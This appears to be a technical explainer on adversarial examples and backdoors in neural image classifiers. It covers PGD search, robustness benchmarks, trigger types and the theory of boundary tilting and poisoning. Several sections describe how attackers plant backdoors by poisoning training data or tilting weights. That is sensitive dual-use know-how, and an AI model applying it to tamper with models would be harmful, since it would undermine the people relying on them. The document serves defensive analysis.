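# Using adversarial examples to understand backdoors in neural networks

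## What adversarial examples and backdoors are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a trained machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard example, someone shifts every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, following a pattern computed for a particular neural network, and the network that recognised a truck in the original now outputs "frog". A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants in the model itself, most often by tampering with its training data. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a pattern called the trigger, in which case it outputs a particular class, called the target class. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the target class.

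Research on adversarial examples in deep networks goes back to 2013, and research on backdoors in them to 2017. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside because in both cases a small change to the input makes the network output a wrong class, often with high confidence. An analyst who suspects a backdoor can therefore use the search methods and measurements that researchers built for adversarial examples. But nearly every ordinarily trained network has adversarial examples, so finding one is no evidence of a backdoor.

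What separates them is when the attacker acts. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, put adversarial examples among evasion attacks, which happen at inference, when the finished model is in use. A backdoor attack needs two moments: the attacker embeds the exploit during training and sets it off later with the trigger. (There are also attacks that corrupt the training data and never touch a later input. They have no trigger, and they matter less here.)

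### Class scores and the decision boundary

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of pixel values (scaled here to run from 0 to 1), and computes a score $z_k(x)$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The prediction is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their scores are equal and no other class scores higher. Moving an input across this boundary changes the prediction.

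A toy model helps. Take images of four pixels and two classes, cat and dog, and let the difference between the cat score and the dog score be

$$g(x)=2x_1-x_2+x_3-2x_4+0.3$$

On a uniformly grey image, with all four pixels at 0.5, the pixel terms cancel and $g=0.3$, so the model predicts cat with a probability of 57%. The boundary is the flat surface where $g=0$. In a real network the boundary is curved and nobody can write it down, but close to any one image a flat surface is often a decent approximation.

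### Measuring a perturbation

Write the altered image as $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. "Slightly" needs a number, and three are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The L1 size is the total change, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. Most robustness research on small images uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

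In the toy model, $\delta=(-0.06,\,0.06,\,-0.06,\,0.06)$ lowers $g$ by 0.36, to $-0.06$, which flips the prediction to dog. This perturbation has an L-infinity size of 0.06, an L2 size of 0.12 and an L1 size of 0.24. The distance to the boundary also depends on the norm. It is 0.05 in L-infinity, where the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary changes every pixel slightly, and 0.15 in L1, where it changes only one heavily weighted pixel.

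A search for such a perturbation can be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the result must be one particular class. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, but very different when there are a thousand. Backdoor work relies on targeted search because a backdoor usually makes the network output one particular class. The analyst doesn't know which class that is, and so has to try them all.

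### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse for this search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class $y$ a low probability; the usual choice is $L(x,y)=-\log p_y(x)$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. PGD keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

$$x^{(s+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(s)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(x^{(s)},y\big)\Big)$$

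Here $x^{(s)}$ is the image after $s$ steps, starting from the original or from a random point close to it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, for each pixel, and $\alpha$ is the length of the step. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. A targeted search replaces $y$ with the target class and the plus sign with a minus. With an L2 limit, the gradient is divided by its L2 length instead of reduced to signs, and the whole perturbation is shrunk when it is longer than the limit.

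On the grey toy image with $\alpha=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.06$, each step lowers $g$ by 0.12. Three steps take it from 0.3 to 0.18, 0.06 and then $-0.06$, where the prediction becomes dog. A fourth step would put every pixel 0.08 from its original value, so the projection would bring each back to a distance of 0.06.

Real gradients change direction from point to point, so PGD can get stuck, and a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. A small demonstration in ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a stored copy of a robustness benchmark's documentation, shows the effect on 50 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The classifier had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples with their correct labels. It got 92% of the unmodified images right. Plain PGD within 8/255 lowered its accuracy to 58%, and two stronger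 variants run one after the other lowered it to 52%.

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in turn so that the result depends less on the choice of step size. When they re-tested published defences with it, one defence's accuracy under attack fell from the 66.9% its inventors had reported to 26.93%, and another's fell from 32.32% to 0.28%. Some defences only make the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples, without removing the examples themselves. An analyst who runs PGD on a suspect model and finds none may therefore have missed them.

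### How robust the best image classifiers are

The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each one within the limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack and, when available, attacks tailored to a particular defence. It excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or contain an optimisation loop, because these features tend to hinder the search for adversarial examples more than they improve the model's robustness.

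An ordinarily trained network scores 0.00% on it. That holds for a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and for a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized architecture, on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in a thousand classes. The best adversarially trained models do far better, though how much better depends on which column one reads. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled these top AutoAttack scores in July 2026:

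| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four use the same method, MeanSparse, which post-processes a model that has already been adversarially trained. The documentation copied by ecosyste.ms lists the same MeanSparse models two to three points lower (73.10% on CIFAR-10 and 58.92% on ImageNet) and ranks other models first, at 73.71% and 59.68%. Neither source explains the difference. The most likely reason is that the lower figures come from a tailored attack that did better than AutoAttack, since RobustBench aims to report the best known attack on each model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the 73.71% model first. The lower figures seem safer to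 quote.

So in 2026 an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 3% can still fool the best CIFAR-10 classifier on the leaderboard on about a quarter of images. At the end of 2020 the best classifier was right on 65.87% of images under attack, according to RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. Progress since then is hard to judge because the newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Robust models are also less accurate on clean images than the same or a closely related architecture without adversarial training, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

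Reported robustness also depends on which images are tested. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robust Swin-L network, a large vision transformer, was 62.3% accurate under AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images. The leaderboard's documentation lists what appears to be the same network at 59.56%. With 1,000 images, a gap of three points is about the most we would expect from chance. Testing with a single attack can also overstate robustness. In the same paper, a ResNet-101 was 46.5% accurate under 100-step PGD but 42.2% accurate under AutoAttack.

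None of this measures robustness to other kinds of change. On CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, the ordinary network in the ecosyste.ms copy keeps 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained ones keep 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is a bad case for adversarial training, which helps on average across many kinds of corruption. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagree and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance, on the images built against it. The majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The images were built to be hard, but even 17 robust models that had no part in building them agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. High robust accuracy applies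 only to images very close to natural ones, and many backdoor triggers change an image more than that.

### One perturbation for many inputs

PGD as described produces a perturbation for one image, and on another image it may do nothing. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that changes the prediction on most inputs:

$$\Pr_x\big[f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big]\geq 1-\xi,\qquad \|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon$$

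where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $\xi$ is the share of failures the attacker will put up with. The search hardly differs from PGD: average the gradient over a batch of images and update one shared $\delta$. A targeted version sends most images to one chosen class. A close relative, the adversarial patch, drops the limit on how far a pixel may change and restricts the change to a small region, so that an attacker can print it and stick it on an object.

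Adding an adversarial pattern of this kind to any image makes the model output one particular class, which is most of what a backdoor does. Unlike a backdoor, the pattern works without anyone having tampered with the model.

### Backdoors and their triggers

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoored model as one that performs two tasks with the same outputs. It classifies inputs correctly, about as accurately as a clean model, unless they contain a trigger, in which case it gives the label the attacker wants. In the simplest case, the attacker overlays a fixed pixel pattern and always wants the same label. Their definition also covers triggers that already occur in the world, such as a car of a rare colour or a certain combination of words, which require no change to the input. The hidden task can also go beyond giving one wrong label.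 For example, they built a model that counts faces in a photo but identifies particular people when the trigger is present.

Two numbers describe an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples the attacker has altered. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 1% means 500 of them. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. With $T(x)$ for the image after the trigger goes on, $t$ for the target class and $y$ for the true class:

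$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{x: y\neq t \text{ and } f(T(x))=t\}}{\#\{x: y\neq t\}}$$

Measuring a backdoor's success rate requires leaving out images that already belong to the target class. These make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so including them would give even a model unaffected by the trigger a success rate near 10%. A careful experiment also applies the trigger to a clean model. If that model's predictions change too, the trigger is working partly as a universal perturbation, and less of its success is due to the planted backdoor.

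Triggers come in many forms. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that pits 20 attacks against 32 defences, sort them by whether a person can see them, whether they cover the whole image and whether they vary from image to image. Five recur throughout the literature:

- BadNets stamps a small visible patch, for example a white square in a corner, onto some training images and changes their labels to the target class.
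- Blended mixes a faint copy of another picture or a noise pattern into the whole image.
- WaNet bends the image very slightly, like a reflection in uneven glass, so the trigger is a distortion and the resulting pixel differences depend on the picture underneath.
- An input-dependent trigger comes from a second network that the attacker trains alongside the classifier, and it produces a different pattern for every image.
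- A clean-label attack alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

WaNet and input-dependent triggers require control of the training process, while the other attacks require only access to the data. Clean-label attacks are stealthy, but their poisoning rate is limited because the attacker can't alter more images than the target class contains. The attacker also has to stop the model from learning the class from the images' ordinary content and ignoring the patch. One well-known version uses adversarial perturbations to make the poisoned images hard to recognise, so that the patch becomes the easiest thing to learn.

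The choice of norm also matters for backdoor triggers. A white 3-by-3 patch on a black corner of a CIFAR-10 image changes 27 colour values by the full range, which gives an L-infinity size of 1, an L2 size of 5.2 and an L1 size of 27. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has sizes of 0.03, 1.7 and 96 by the same measures. The patch is much larger by L-infinity and L2 but much smaller by L1, so an analyst who searches for a trigger with a limit on the wrong norm can miss it.

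### How the three compare

| | Who changes what | When | Access needed | Does one pattern work on all inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The attacker changes one input | After training | The weights, many queries, or a similar model to practise on | No, each input needs its own |
| Universal perturbation | The attacker adds one pattern to many inputs | After training | The same, plus a sample of inputs | On most of them |
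| Backdoor trigger | The attacker changes the model, then usually the input | During training or by editing the weights, and again in use | The training data, the training code or the weights | Usually, except for input-dependent triggers |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a pixel-pattern backdoor is effectively a universal perturbation that takes extra work to create. It has the same effect as an adversarial patch, but the attacker has to modify the model rather than just observe it.

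That seems right for pixel patterns and a bit harsh in general. The attacker who finds a universal perturbation has to take whatever pattern the search returns. The attacker who plants a backdoor picks the pattern, which can be a single pixel, an everyday object or a word, and can pick it before the model exists. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own attack depends on this freedom. It hides in the code that computes the training loss and never gives the attacker a look at the data or at the finished model. During training the code makes triggered copies of the images it is processing and replaces the ordinary loss with a weighted sum,

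$$\ell=\alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}}+\alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

with an optional third term for evading defences. The first part rewards correct labels on normal images and the second rewards the attacker's label on triggered ones. Set beside PGD, the symmetry is plain. PGD holds the weights fixed and searches for a pattern that produces the wrong class. Planting a backdoor holds the pattern fixed and searches for weights that do the same, which is roughly why the two end up looking alike in the model's geometry.

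### What the analyst has to work with

How much of this an analyst can use depends on what they have access to. The weights are the most useful. With them the analyst can compute gradients, run PGD towards every class, estimate how far images lie from the decision boundary and how thick that boundary is, and record the network's activations. A few methods need only the weights and no data. Wu and colleagues list one called CLP, which removes channels that are unusually sensitive to their input.

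Often the analyst has only query access, meaning they can send inputs and read the outputs, as with a model behind a web service. If the outputs include probabilities, search is still possible but takes many queries. Reznik and colleagues generated their images without gradients, using an evolutionary method that tries 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 per image. Their search adjusted only 130 numbers fed to an image generator, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. When the service returns only the winning class, each query gives less information, so the search needs even more of them. Query access suits narrower questions, such as whether a particular suspicious input keeps its class when the analyst brightens it or pastes other images over it.

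With a few hundred clean samples, meaning images the analyst trusts and can label, the analyst can test whether one perturbation sends most of them to the same class and whether some class is far easier to reach than the rest. A search on a single image shows only that the image has an adversarial example, which the analyst could already assume. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method for reconstructing triggers, needs both the model's weights and clean samples. Repairing the model also requires clean samples, at least to check that it still works afterwards.

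Analysts who have the training set can also look for tampered samples, such as images whose activations differ from those of the rest of their class or images the model learns suspiciously fast, and then retrain without them. They may also be able to trace where the images came from. But a model can have a backdoor even if its training set is clean, because an attacker who edits the weights or hides the poisoning in the loss code leaves no altered images there.

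An analyst examining a suspect model almost never knows the trigger. Researchers can report an attack success rate because they planted the backdoor themselves. The analyst can compute that rate only for triggers they have guessed or reconstructed, and a low rate may just mean they have the wrong trigger.

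## Why a backdoor acts like a planted adversarial direction

The simplest way to give a model a backdoor is to rotate its decision boundary. Ordinary training can rotate the boundary in the same way by accident, which gives the model unusually strong adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016) named this rotation boundary tilting in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

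### Boundary tilting

Adversarial examples seem paradoxical because a classifier can get 95% of test images right, yet a tiny change to almost any image can make it predict another class. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues explained this using a linear model, where tiny changes to many pixels, each matching the sign of that pixel's weight, add up to a large change in the score. The total grows with the number of pixels.

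Tanay and Griffin objected that the score itself grows just as fast, so the relative effect stays the same. To check, they enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations that fooled them were equally visible, even though the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels. They also built two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise, so changing its prediction required repainting the right half, which produces a genuine image of the other class.

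Their own explanation starts from the fact that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Training determines where the decision boundary cuts through that part, but barely constrains the boundary's angle outside it. A boundary tilted almost parallel to the data can separate the classes as well as a perpendicular one, but it passes much closer to every image. Random perturbations rarely cross it, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the shortest path across.

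They measure the lean as the angle between the classifier's weights and those of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. When the angle is zero, an adversarial perturbation has to turn the average image of one class into that of the other. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the size of the perturbation needed shrinks towards zero.

### A worked example in two dimensions

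Take a linear classifier that scores an input as $w\cdot x$ and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Suppose that the data do not vary at all along some direction $u$ of length 1, so that $u\cdot x=0$ for every natural input. Adding a multiple of $u$ to the weights then changes none of the scores:

$$w'=w+ku,\qquad w'\cdot x=w\cdot x+k\,(u\cdot x)=w\cdot x$$

The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w'\cdot x|/\|w'\|_2$. As $k$ grows, the numerator stays the same and the denominator increases, so the boundary moves closer to every input.

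With $w=(1,0)$, $u=(0,1)$ and $k=10$, the new weights are $(1,10)$. All natural inputs lie on the horizontal axis, and the boundary, which was vertical, is now less than 6 degrees from that axis. The input $x=(2,0)$ scores 2 under both sets of weights, but its distance to the boundary falls from 2 to $2/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.2.

Adding the fixed shift $-0.3u$, which is $(0,-0.3)$, doesn't change the original classifier's score but lowers the tilted classifier's score by 3. The tilted score of $x$ drops from 2 to $-1$, so $x$ changes class, as does every other positive input that scored below 3. The shift is a universal perturbation that acts as a trigger. The opposite shift, $+0.3u$, turns every negative input that scored above $-3$ positive, so a linear tilt always plants two backdoors with opposite target classes.

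A gradient search would find this trigger immediately, because the gradient of the score is $w'$, which points within 6 degrees of $u$. The tilted boundary is also about ten times thinner, because the class probabilities change ten times as fast across it.

Real data vary at least a little in almost every direction, and the tilt magnifies that variation along with the trigger. For normally distributed data centred on the boundary, Tanay and Griffin derived the share of inputs that change class. Starting from an upright boundary, their formula becomes

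$$\text{share changed}=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(k\,\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_w}\Big)$$

where $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations of the data along $u$ and along $w$. With $k=10$, 3.2% of inputs change class if the data vary a hundredth as much along $u$ as along $w$, and 0.3% if they vary a thousandth as much. In their own example the ratio is a thousandth, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of inputs.

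So a trigger needs to be long compared with the data's natural spread in its direction, and its absolute length matters much less. Image data has almost no spread in many directions, most of which are fine pixel-to-pixel patterns that people can't see.

Tanay and Griffin argue that ordinary training tilts a boundary through overfitting. A classifier can fit a few more training examples by relying on a direction in which the data barely vary, but this requires large weights. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a strong penalty on large weights moved the boundary back towards the nearest-centroid boundary, and a weak penalty allowed strong adversarial examples.

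### Planting the tilt on purpose

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, used this mechanism as an attack. They tilted a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s along the direction in which the training images vary least. As they increased the amount of tilt, $k$, up to 100, the error rate stayed at 2.0%, but the perturbation needed to fool the classifier kept shrinking.

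Their next example is a full backdoor, with a chosen trigger and target class. In MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits, the top-left pixel is always black. They added one unit to each hidden layer to carry this pixel's value $p$ to the output, where it adds $kp$ to the score for "0". On normal digits $p=0$, so the scores don't change. Suppose an image of a 7 scores 10 for "7" and 2 for "0", and let $k=1{,}000$. Brightening the corner pixel by 3 of its 255 steps adds almost 12 points to the score for "0", so the network classifies the image as "0".

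Few datasets have a pixel that never changes, so they also developed a version for existing layers. It rewrites the weights so that the directions in which the training images vary least drive the directions in which the layer's outputs vary most. They applied it to the first layer of a four-layer network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, using 32 directions and $k=40$. Test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median L2 size of an adversarial perturbation, over 1,000 test images, fell by a factor of about 22, from 1.5 to 0.067.

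This is strong evidence that accuracy on clean data barely limits how vulnerable a model can be. The result doesn't carry over directly to modern image classifiers, because the early layers of a convolutional network process a few pixels at a time and have too few dimensions to tilt much. Later layers have flat directions, but these are hard to reach through small changes to the image.

For those networks they used poisoning instead. They took a photograph of an apple, kept only the part in the directions that hold the last 0.5% of CIFAR-10's variance, and added this faint pattern to some training images with a fixed target label. The pattern was three times as strong as what 99% of the training images naturally contain. They trained a separate network for each of five apples. With half of the training data poisoned, accuracy on clean images averaged 94.9%, compared with 95.2% for a clean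 network. The networks became extremely vulnerable to the pattern at poisoning rates of 50%, 1% and 0.1% (50 images), and the effect dropped off sharply only at 0.01% (five images).

The 0.1% figure makes the attack look slightly more effective than it is. To help the network learn, Tanay and colleagues started training with the pattern at ten times its final strength and faded it over the first 50 of 200 epochs. An attacker who can only add a fixed set of images to someone else's dataset can't do that. Tanay and colleagues also measured how far accuracy fell on triggered images, not what share of them the network assigned to the target class.

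Unlike a linear tilt, the idealised backdoor in that experiment has a threshold. It leaves the classifier unchanged while the amount of the pattern in an image is below the threshold, and outputs the target class above it. Near a clean image, the model's output doesn't depend on the pattern, so the gradient there contains no trace of it, whereas in a linear model a single gradient reveals the trigger. A trained network can fall anywhere between these two cases, so a search that starts from clean images may have to move some distance before the gradient becomes useful.

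### How strong a trigger has to be

The two-dimensional example suggests that the best trigger lies where the data vary least. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved a version of this for attacks that add one constant trigger to a share $\rho$ of the training data and relabel those samples. They count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, is of the same order as a clean model's error on clean inputs. If error means the average absolute gap between predicted and ideal probabilities, their upper bounds simplify to

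$$\text{error on clean inputs}\le\frac{r+h}{1-\rho},\qquad \text{error on triggered inputs}\le\frac{r+h}{\rho}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary learning error on the poisoned dataset, which usually shrinks as the dataset grows. The other term, $h$, measures how far clean data spread in the trigger's direction. It is the share of clean inputs that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average along that direction, taken for whichever class has more of them. (The bounds also require that the trigger not point too closely along the line between the two class averages, unless it is long.)

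At a poisoning rate of 1%, the error on triggered inputs can be up to a hundred times $r+h$, so $h$ has to be very small. For normally distributed data, a trigger 8 standard deviations long gives $h=4.6\%$, which puts the bound above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. At 16 standard deviations, $h$ is 0.006% and contributes only 0.6% to the error. That trigger has a length of 0.16 if the standard deviation in the chosen direction is 0.01, and 16 if it is 1. The bound is loose, and real attacks work with shorter triggers, but boundary tilting would also predict that the required length is proportional to the standard deviation.

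For normally distributed data, Wang and colleagues show that the best trigger direction is the one in which the data vary least, and that the required trigger length grows like $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples. Going from 50,000 samples to a million therefore raises the required length by only 13%. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. In a simulation with two classes, error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger was at right angles to the line between the class averages, which was also the direction of least variance. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a corner patch with a pixel value of 15 out of 255 sent 87% of triggered images to the target class, and one with a value of 30 sent 99%.

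*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, May 2026) presents a theory that seems to contradict this, in which strengthening the trigger helps the attack only up to a point and then weakens it. The results differ because Wang and colleagues use the same trigger during and after training, while Flynn and colleagues change only the training trigger and keep the later one fixed. They do this because an attacker may be able to edit training images freely but only put a small sticker on a real road sign.

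The two-dimensional example is enough to reproduce both results. Let the poisoned inputs score 2 and let the attacker's label call for a score of $-1$, so that a training trigger of length $a$ should lower the score by 3. Training chooses the tilt $k$ to bring $ka$ close to 3 while keeping the weights small, which means minimising $\rho(ka-3)^2+\lambda k^2$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. The solution is

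$$k=\frac{3a}{a^2+\lambda/\rho}$$

With $\lambda/\rho=0.09$:

| Training trigger length | Tilt $k$ | Score drop from a fixed trigger of length 0.3 | Score drop from a trigger as long as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 0.83 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 2.97 |

A very weak training trigger would need a steep tilt, which the penalty on weights prevents, while a very strong one needs hardly any tilt, so the model learns little sensitivity and a trigger of fixed strength has little effect after training. But if the trigger used after training grows along with the training trigger, the attack only gets better. The formula that Flynn and colleagues derive for linear models with squared loss follows the same pattern, with the trigger's length in the numerator and its square in the denominator.

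They also tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's airplanes and automobiles, with 5% poisoning and a trigger on the 2-by-2 block of pixels in the top-left corner. At test time, the trigger had an L2 norm of 0.5, which changes each of the 12 colour values by about 37 steps out of 255. Averaged over 25 runs, the attack success rate peaked at a finite training strength and then fell, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. Training images with a strong trigger are easy to tell apart from clean ones, so the model can fit them with less loss of fit to the clean data. When they changed the trigger's direction but kept its size fixed, the attack worked best along directions in which the images vary least. The two theories therefore agree on direction. Flynn and colleagues prove their results only for linear models on normally distributed data, so the ResNet-18 runs are the only support for deep networks,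 and they cover just two classes.

Neither theory determines how few poisoned samples an attacker needs. In the bound from Wang and colleagues, a single poisoned sample makes $1/\rho$ equal to $n$, which makes the guarantee useless. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one sample can be enough even if the attacker has never seen the training data. The poisoned sample is the trigger alone, rather than an image with the trigger added. It is a vector of length $r$ in a random direction, with the attacker's label.

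The proof is simplest when the clean data don't use that direction. In a linear classifier trained with hinge loss, a sample changes the weights only until its score reaches 1. Clean samples don't affect the weight along this direction, so it can grow to $Cr$, where $C$ sets how much training errors count relative to the penalty on weights. The poisoned sample then scores $Cr\cdot r=Cr^2$, which exceeds 1 when $r>1/\sqrt{C}$. The best poisoned classifier gives exactly the same predictions on clean data as the best clean one. In a check with an added input that was always zero, the predictions on 100 test samples matched to two decimal places. This is another case of boundary tilting, but here the tilt comes from training.

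When the clean data do use the direction, the required length grows with the size of the dataset, because thousands of clean samples may push the classifier the other way. For a linear classifier trained on 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size, the formula requires a poisoned sample more than 4,000 times as long as the longest real one. Much shorter samples worked in experiments. When the task was to separate CIFAR-10's vehicles from its animals, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest real image, but the trigger used was about four times as long as that image. A trigger that large would push pixel values outside their normal range, so for images this attack is still more a mathematical result than a practical threat. It seems more plausible for data such as a spam filter's word counts, where both the sample and the trigger stayed within the size of real data. Peinemann and colleagues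 didn't study whether a defender would notice the sample, and their guarantee for neural networks covers only networks without bias terms.

### Features that predict but do not last

Boundary tilting describes where a weakness lies but doesn't explain why a network would rely on such directions. One answer is that they contain useful information. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that images are full of non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct class, even on new images, but that a small perturbation can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns because they help it classify images correctly. People don't see them, so the network's mistake looks senseless when a perturbation reverses them.

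The main evidence is an experiment in which researchers perturb each image adversarially towards a wrong class and label it with that class, so that every label looks wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classifies unaltered images correctly far more often than the labels would suggest, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this result among the facts that any theory of adversarial examples must explain.

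In a poisoned dataset, a backdoor trigger is also a predictive but non-robust feature. Every training image that contains the trigger has the target label, so the trigger predicts that label better than almost any natural feature does. It is non-robust because a small change to the image can add or remove it. Learning the trigger lowers the network's training loss in the same way as learning a faint texture that frogs happen to have.

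But the trigger predicts the label only in the poisoned data. Removing a backdoor should therefore leave accuracy on clean images unchanged, whereas removing a natural non-robust feature should reduce it somewhat. Tanay and colleagues similarly distinguished the features a model uses to classify natural images from "backdoor" features that natural images never activate. Their account fits planted backdoors very well. It doesn't easily explain the mislabelling experiment if it is meant to cover all natural adversarial examples, because perturbing images along a direction that clean images don't activate couldn't teach a network anything about clean images.

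A more recent account starts from a common assumption in interpretability research, that a network represents each feature it has learned as a direction in its internal activations. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. This interference does little harm on natural images because only a few features are active at once. As an example of features outnumbering dimensions, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that a ResNet-18 ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 dimensions.

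An attacker can exploit the overlap between features. Suppose 400 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. A natural image that fully activates five of them adds 0.5 to the target, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.6. An attacker who activates all 400 by just 0.05 each adds $400\times0.05\times0.1=2$. The L2 size of that change is 1, and a change of the same size to the target feature alone would add only 1. The perturbation is a mixture of hundreds of unrelated features, which would explain why adversarial perturbations tend to look like noise.

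Gorton and Lewis tested this with small networks that represent 100 features using 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer led the networks to superpose more of them, and the networks mostly became easier to attack. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much in the non-robust one. Exceptions included a dip in vulnerability when features paired up in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. In a full-sized ResNet-18, they could vary robustness but not superposition, so they tested only whether robustness affects superposition. They estimated superposition by how well a second network could break the ResNet's activations down into separate features. The activations of more robust versions were easier to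 break down, suggesting less superposition.

If the superposition account is right, a trigger is one more feature for the network to store, and storing it should barely affect performance on clean data, where the trigger never appears. The trigger feature's direction would overlap with the directions of many natural features. A perturbation that looks nothing like the trigger could activate it through these overlaps, and an analyst searching for the trigger might find that perturbation first. This is an inference from the account and was not tested in the toy networks, which contained no backdoors.

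### Where the analogy breaks down

The planted-direction picture works best for a faint pattern added to the whole image and worst for a visible patch, the oldest kind of trigger. A BadNets patch replaces pixels, so the change it makes depends on the original image, and no single vector $u$ describes it. For example, a white square on a white corner changes nothing. The network has to recognise a small square with sharp edges, much as it recognises a wheel, and any fixed direction that corresponds to the backdoor must be in its internal activations rather than in pixel space. The same is true of WaNet's distortions and of triggers that differ from image to image.

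Patch attacks don't need low-variance directions either. Wang and colleagues measured how much four attacks change CIFAR-10 images in each dimension, relative to the natural variation there. WaNet and two adaptive attacks, designed to make triggered images harder to separate from clean ones, made their largest relative changes where the data vary little, while BadNets didn't show this pattern. They took this as confirmation that the other three attacks are more effective, but a patch attack reached 99% success in their own experiments. Using a low-variance direction seems to let the attacker make the trigger smaller and less visible.

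A trigger that has to survive processing is the other poor fit. The perturbations that fooled the tilted SVHN network had a median L2 size of 0.067. Spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, that is about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale, so saving the picture in an 8-bit format would round it away. The attacker can use a longer trigger in the same direction, but the advantage of the flat direction starts to disappear as the trigger grows.

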